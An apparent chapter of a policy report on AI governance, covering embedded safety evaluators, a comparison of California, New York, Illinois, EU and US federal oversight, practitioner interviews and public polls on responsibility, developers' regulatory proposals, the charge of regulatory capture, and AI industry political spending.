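An *embedded evaluator* is an outside safety assessor who works at a developer with access like an employee's. The evaluator could read internal messages, watch a training run and ask an engineer why a test was cancelled. This would solve much of the problem of internal models, because the evaluator would not have to wait for a release or a quarterly summary to learn about them.

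The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed government inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Each plant has at least two, with free access to the site, and the agency moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The FAA's representatives inside Boeing had comparable access, but Boeing paid them, and the FAA still did not learn how dangerous the flight-control software MCAS was.

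Outside evaluators therefore need more than access. If the developer employs the evaluator, or can end the arrangement at any time, the evaluator may have to choose between reporting a problem and keeping future access. A confidentiality agreement might also forbid the evaluator to tell a regulator anything. Even an evaluator who is free to speak needs to reach someone with the power to act. An evaluator in California who expected a dangerous release could warn Cal OES, but SB 53 doesn't give the agency the power to stop the release.

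Developers have legitimate worries about outside evaluators. An evaluator who moves between rival developers could carry trade secrets, and every extra account with access to model weights is another that a thief might steal. Making evaluators government employees, checking their backgrounds and banning them from working for competitors for some time afterwards would reduce these risks. Evaluators could also look at most safety evidence without being able to copy the weights.

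Embedded evaluators can miss things too. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had resident inspectors while acid was eating through its reactor lid. An evaluator who works with the same people every day may come to share their assumptions, so outside specialists would still need to review the evidence from time to time.

### Information, enforcement and speed

These laws can be judged most directly on information, enforcement and timely correction, three of the five conditions of delegation. The ratings below are for catastrophic risks. They would be more favourable for everyday harms, where courts can do much to meet these conditions.

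| | Information | Enforcement | Timely correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Partial: reports and summaries, but no access to models | Weak: small fines and one enforcer | Weak: 15 days to report most incidents, and no power under SB 53 to stop a release |
| New York, from 2027 | Partial: similar reports, with a specialised office to read them | Weak: fines still small | Moderate: 72-hour reports and a power to make new rules |
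| Illinois, from 2027 | Partial: yearly audits from 2028, against the developer's own standards | Weak: fines still small | Weak to moderate: 72-hour reports, but slow audits |
| European Union | Fairly good on paper: officials can demand documents and test models | Strong on paper: large fines | Moderate: power to withdraw a model, but usually after release |
| US federal government | Weak: developers volunteer for review | Strong but legally uncertain | Fast but unpredictable |

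The EU has the best combination of powers, but it has held them for only a few months, and its fines will deter little if it doesn't impose them. The American government has shown that it can stop a model within hours, but it relies on developers to volunteer for the review that might show when it should. American states are collecting information but can't do much with it yet.

Timing is the hardest condition for all of them to meet. A developer that releases a new model every two months releases six between yearly audits. If its engineers discover a fault like Larch's two weeks before a launch, the incident deadlines in these laws have not started, because no incident has occurred. The European AI Office might read about the fault in the developer's report when the model goes on sale. Cal OES might never hear of it, because falsified sensor readings do not clearly fall within any of SB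 53's categories of catastrophe. During those two weeks, only the developer both knows about the fault and can prevent the release.

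## Interviews, polls and lobbying records on who is responsible

When only a developer knows about a fault, its staff will deal with it in time only if some of them see that as their job. Researchers have been asking people who build AI about this since at least 2019. Most of those asked worked on ordinary commercial systems rather than frontier models, but frontier developers may well share their habits.

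### Whose job it is

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. All of them thought ethics was a critical part of their work, but they spread responsibility for it widely. In their account, legislators, employers and clients set the limits, practitioners built a system within them, and users and the machine then did things nobody had planned. One practitioner said that organisations first ask "is this legal?", while ethics is "nice to think about".

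Orr and Davis concluded that putting the law first "offloads responsibility from individuals and from organizations". One of their interviewees saw an advantage in this, because a chief executive can take a precaution that regulation requires without having to defend it to shareholders.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers accepted that AI systems could do harm but nearly always thought somebody else should deal with it, usually a person earlier or later in the supply chain. An engineer who built translation demos left the problem of bias to the client who would use the software. Another compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer turns the pipe into gun barrels. Widder and Nafus thought such remarks sounded like statements of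 fact rather than excuses.

The engineers felt least responsible when their work could be used in the most ways. If staff at a frontier developer feel the same way, that is a serious problem, because a fault in one general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products.

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies for a Finnish study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019). All six thought ethics was useful but said their development practices did not take it into account. One, who developed medical AI, said his company thought about ethics "even less" because it already had such clear regulations. The researchers nevertheless concluded that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues and raises their awareness of them. Both the remark and the conclusion could be true if rules make developers pay more attention to the dangers they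 cover and less to others. A single remark is weak evidence for this, but consumers in the minimum wage experiment also cared less about fairness once a rule was in place.

### More recent interviews

Roberts and Zarrin (2026), in *From Values to Frameworks*, gave 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents three hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether an agent should use aggressive but legal tactics. Many based their answers on the law, company policy and the customer's choice. One software engineer, referring to Microsoft's note-taking program, asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Others relied on technical safeguards and human review. A third group appealed directly to morality, including a product manager who said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

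Most of the 11 each reasoned in much the same way about every dilemma, so a company's decision about a lawful but worrying product may depend on which employees attend the meeting.

People interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) expected companies to do the bare minimum the law required, and said that companies often treat fines as an acceptable risk. Staff bonuses often depended on targets such as certification, which gave employees a reason to assess their systems generously. The interviewees also doubted the objectivity of company-paid auditors. These are only impressions, but they match the Gujarat trial's findings on auditors paid by the polluting plants they audited.

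*No One to Blame* (2026) finds that when several teams or levels of management share responsibility for an AI system, it can become impossible to name one person who must answer for a bad outcome. The same problem arises between companies and their suppliers. A developer could reduce it by naming the person who must approve each release and giving that person the power to refuse.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. It found that practitioners had become more aware of the harm AI can do and that work to prevent it had become more routine at companies, but that many staff still lacked training and support from their organisations. The review suggests that regulators could use the prospect of new rules to get companies to build up this work before the rules are in place.

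Five of the review's nine writers work for Microsoft, which has an interest in the subject. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, so the studies provide little evidence about Chinese developers. The interview studies are good evidence of how some practitioners think, but they averaged 27 participants each, so they are not good evidence of how many share those views.

### What AI researchers want from regulators

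For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked for frontier developers and four who used to. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of the models that are best at coding and research for their own use.

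The researchers disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One frontier researcher thought verifying that companwere obeying them would be "a nightmare". A forecaster pointed out that the more precisely someone defines a threshold, the less closely it may match the real danger. For example, a law could ban models that score above 90% on a test, but a model that scored 85% might be more dangerous.

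Almost all participants favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far AI has taken over a company's research. This would give regulators better information, but someone would still need the power to act on it. The sample may be unrepresentative, since only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part.

In a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts answered questions about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing each other's answers between rounds. They rated the responsibility of seven groups from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did the group made up of governments, regulators and standards bodies. Users and the wider public, whom the experts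 considered the most vulnerable, received a median of at most 3.

The experts rated each group's responsibility separately, so they could give governments a 5 without lowering the developers' score. One wrote that governments and regulators had "extreme responsibility", even more than private companies. Another argued that developers should bear most of the responsibility because they decide how a model works. Most of the panel evidently did not think a strong regulator would leave developers with little to do.

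The ratings are less useful for deciding who has a moral duty, because Saeri and colleagues told the experts to give one score that took into account who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm. So a developer could get a 5 mainly because it has the necessary engineers.

### What the public wants

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 59% of U.S. adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

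Even so, most people want the government to act. In a September 2026 survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre, eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control should be a government priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents to the same survey thought AI was developing too fast, and that people had little confidence in either party to manage it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the day after the White House accord, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

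These answers are consistent, since someone who distrusts both companies and politicians has good reason to want standards that neither controls. But the pollster did not mention any drawbacks of safety standards, and fewer people might support them if they were told that the standards would delay a useful medical model by six months.

These polls weaken Friedman's democratic argument for full delegation, although polls cannot settle who has a moral duty. If 86% of people want independent standards and Congress has not set any, a developer can hardly claim that the public has accepted the current level of risk.

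### What developers have asked for

Developers have asked for rules too. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that mostly required companies to disclose what they were doing. Dario Amodei thought that the dangers were still too unclear for legislators to write good rules about them. He changed his position in June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous a model could be to cybersecurity. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a regulator like the FAA, with these main features:

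- Every model above a certain amount of computing power would need testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research that could make the other three worse.
- The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. The law would need protections against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.
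- The tester could be a government agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights and promptly report safety incidents.

Amodei's plan would give the government a power like the one the Commerce Department used against Anthropic two days later, but with published limits. The comparison with the FAA is also a warning, because the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX but did not know what Boeing's test pilot had found. Outside testing would help only if the testers could also see a developer's own worrying results.

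On 30 November, Amodei went further and called for Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block the training of models as well as their release. VandeHei and Allen reported that he also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Power over training matters because OpenAI's failure in September happened during a training run, which a regulator with power only over releases could not have stopped.

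In a memo published the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each new threshold. They wrote that even an AI that shared human goals perfectly might be dangerous, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Their plan would depend heavily on who sets the thresholds and who judges the proof. The forecaster's problem with red lines would also apply, since there is no agreed way to measure how far a machine's intelligence exceeds a person's.

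### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called them "regulatory capture". He argued that they would impose fixed costs that large developers can absorb, but that would not work for the many small models businesses adapt for their own purposes.

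George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) set out the classic theory of capture. It argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit, because the state can do things for it that it cannot do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors. One of its examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline since the board's creation in 1938. If a rule costs ten million travellers $5 a year each and gives ten airlines an extra $5 million each, every airline has a reason to hire lobbyists, but few travellers will find out about the rule. Politicians need votes and money, and the airlines can offer them more than travellers can.

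Sacks has a point about fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in sales would spend 0.05% of that, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Legislators can exempt small companies, as California does for most of its requirements, and Amodei's June plan would exempt models below its computing threshold. The exemption would protect a business that adapts a small model, but not a start-up about to train its first frontier model, the kind of newcomer Anthropic might most want to keep out. Exemptions also reduce safety, because people can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

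The compulsory wait is harder to explain as a plan to burden start-ups, because the heaviest burden would fall on companies that rely on their own best models to build the next ones, including Anthropic. But the wait might also protect the leading company, since a rival two months behind could not skip it to catch up. Nobody can work out Amodei's motives from the proposal alone.

His motives also do not determine whether the rules would be good. Airlines and passengers both benefit when the public trusts aircraft inspections. If developers propose a rule, legislators should get independent advice on the threshold and the costs, and let smaller companies challenge both. Stigler's theory applies equally to companies that want weak rules or none. Japan's nuclear operators captured their regulator by keeping the standards low.

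### Money in politics

AI companies have spent heavily to influence the people who write the rules. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to their disclosures. Much larger sums went to super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

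The largest AI political network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. It wants one set of national rules instead of differing state laws. Meta put $65 million into separate groups that support state politicians friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes strong rules.

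The two networks' most expensive race was that of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety bill and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. These figures come from The Intercept, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, but said the spending had drawn attention to AI.

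Leading the Future became more cautious after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the industry's change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. By 26 October the network had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although it still had $34 million in cash. It had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules. Without disclosure, voters cannot take into account the interests of whoever is paying for an advertisement.

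Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the November elections lost, including the PACs' biggest bet, a candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million on the elections. By the following morning, they had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result, having spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). White adds in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that the groups won all their safe races, so a high overall success rate would prove little.

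*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress. This result doesn't show that voters support safety testing, because a voter who worries about electricity bills may have no opinion about tests for biological weapons risks.

The record is mixed on whether the condition of independence is met. The industry's spending evidently did not get it the Congress it wanted. But a super PAC can influence legislators even when it loses, because others may have watched the campaign against Bores and decided not to write an AI bill, an effect that election results would not show.

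Anthropic's money creates a similar risk. A legislator whom Public First helped elect might hesitate to support a rule that Anthropic disliked. Under Heath's rule against opposing corrective regulation, it would be wrong for a company to pay to defeat a good safety law, but not to pay to pass it. Legislators still lose some independence if they depend on either company's money.

Brockman helped fund a campaign against state AI laws and later signed a memo asking for strict shared limits. He may sincerely prefer national or international rules to fifty different state ones. But Congress has not passed any national rules, so weakening the state laws now would remove some of the few binding rules on American developers.

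### Asking for rules and acting on them

Amodei told ABC News, in *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), that developers had to work out how to make AI reliable, and that "the onus primarily falls on us". By his account, then, asking for regulation does not relieve developers of that duty. It may be part of the duty, since a developer that knows about a danger should warn people who could help control it. But a developer that asks for a safety rule should also follow it before it becomes law.

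A developer can reasonably say that some rules are pointless unless everyone follows them. If one company waits 90 days before using its new model for research and four rivals do not, the main effect may be that the company falls behind. Other precautions work even if only one company takes them. Securing model weights makes them harder to steal whatever rivals do, and an embedded evaluator can find faults in a developer's models even if no other company hires one.

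This makes it possible to check how serious a developer is. A developer that asks Congress to require embedded evaluators has a poor excuse for refusing to let any in. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei describes this and other voluntary changes as first steps towards following his proposed law. These changes are better evidence of responsibility than the essays or the $20 million, although Anthropic can reverse them at any time.

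Even when a precaution needs everyone's cooperation, a developer still has something to do while it waits for the law. If Larch asked for a national rule about AI in water plants and then launched its model on schedule, the residents would be in as much danger as if it had never asked.
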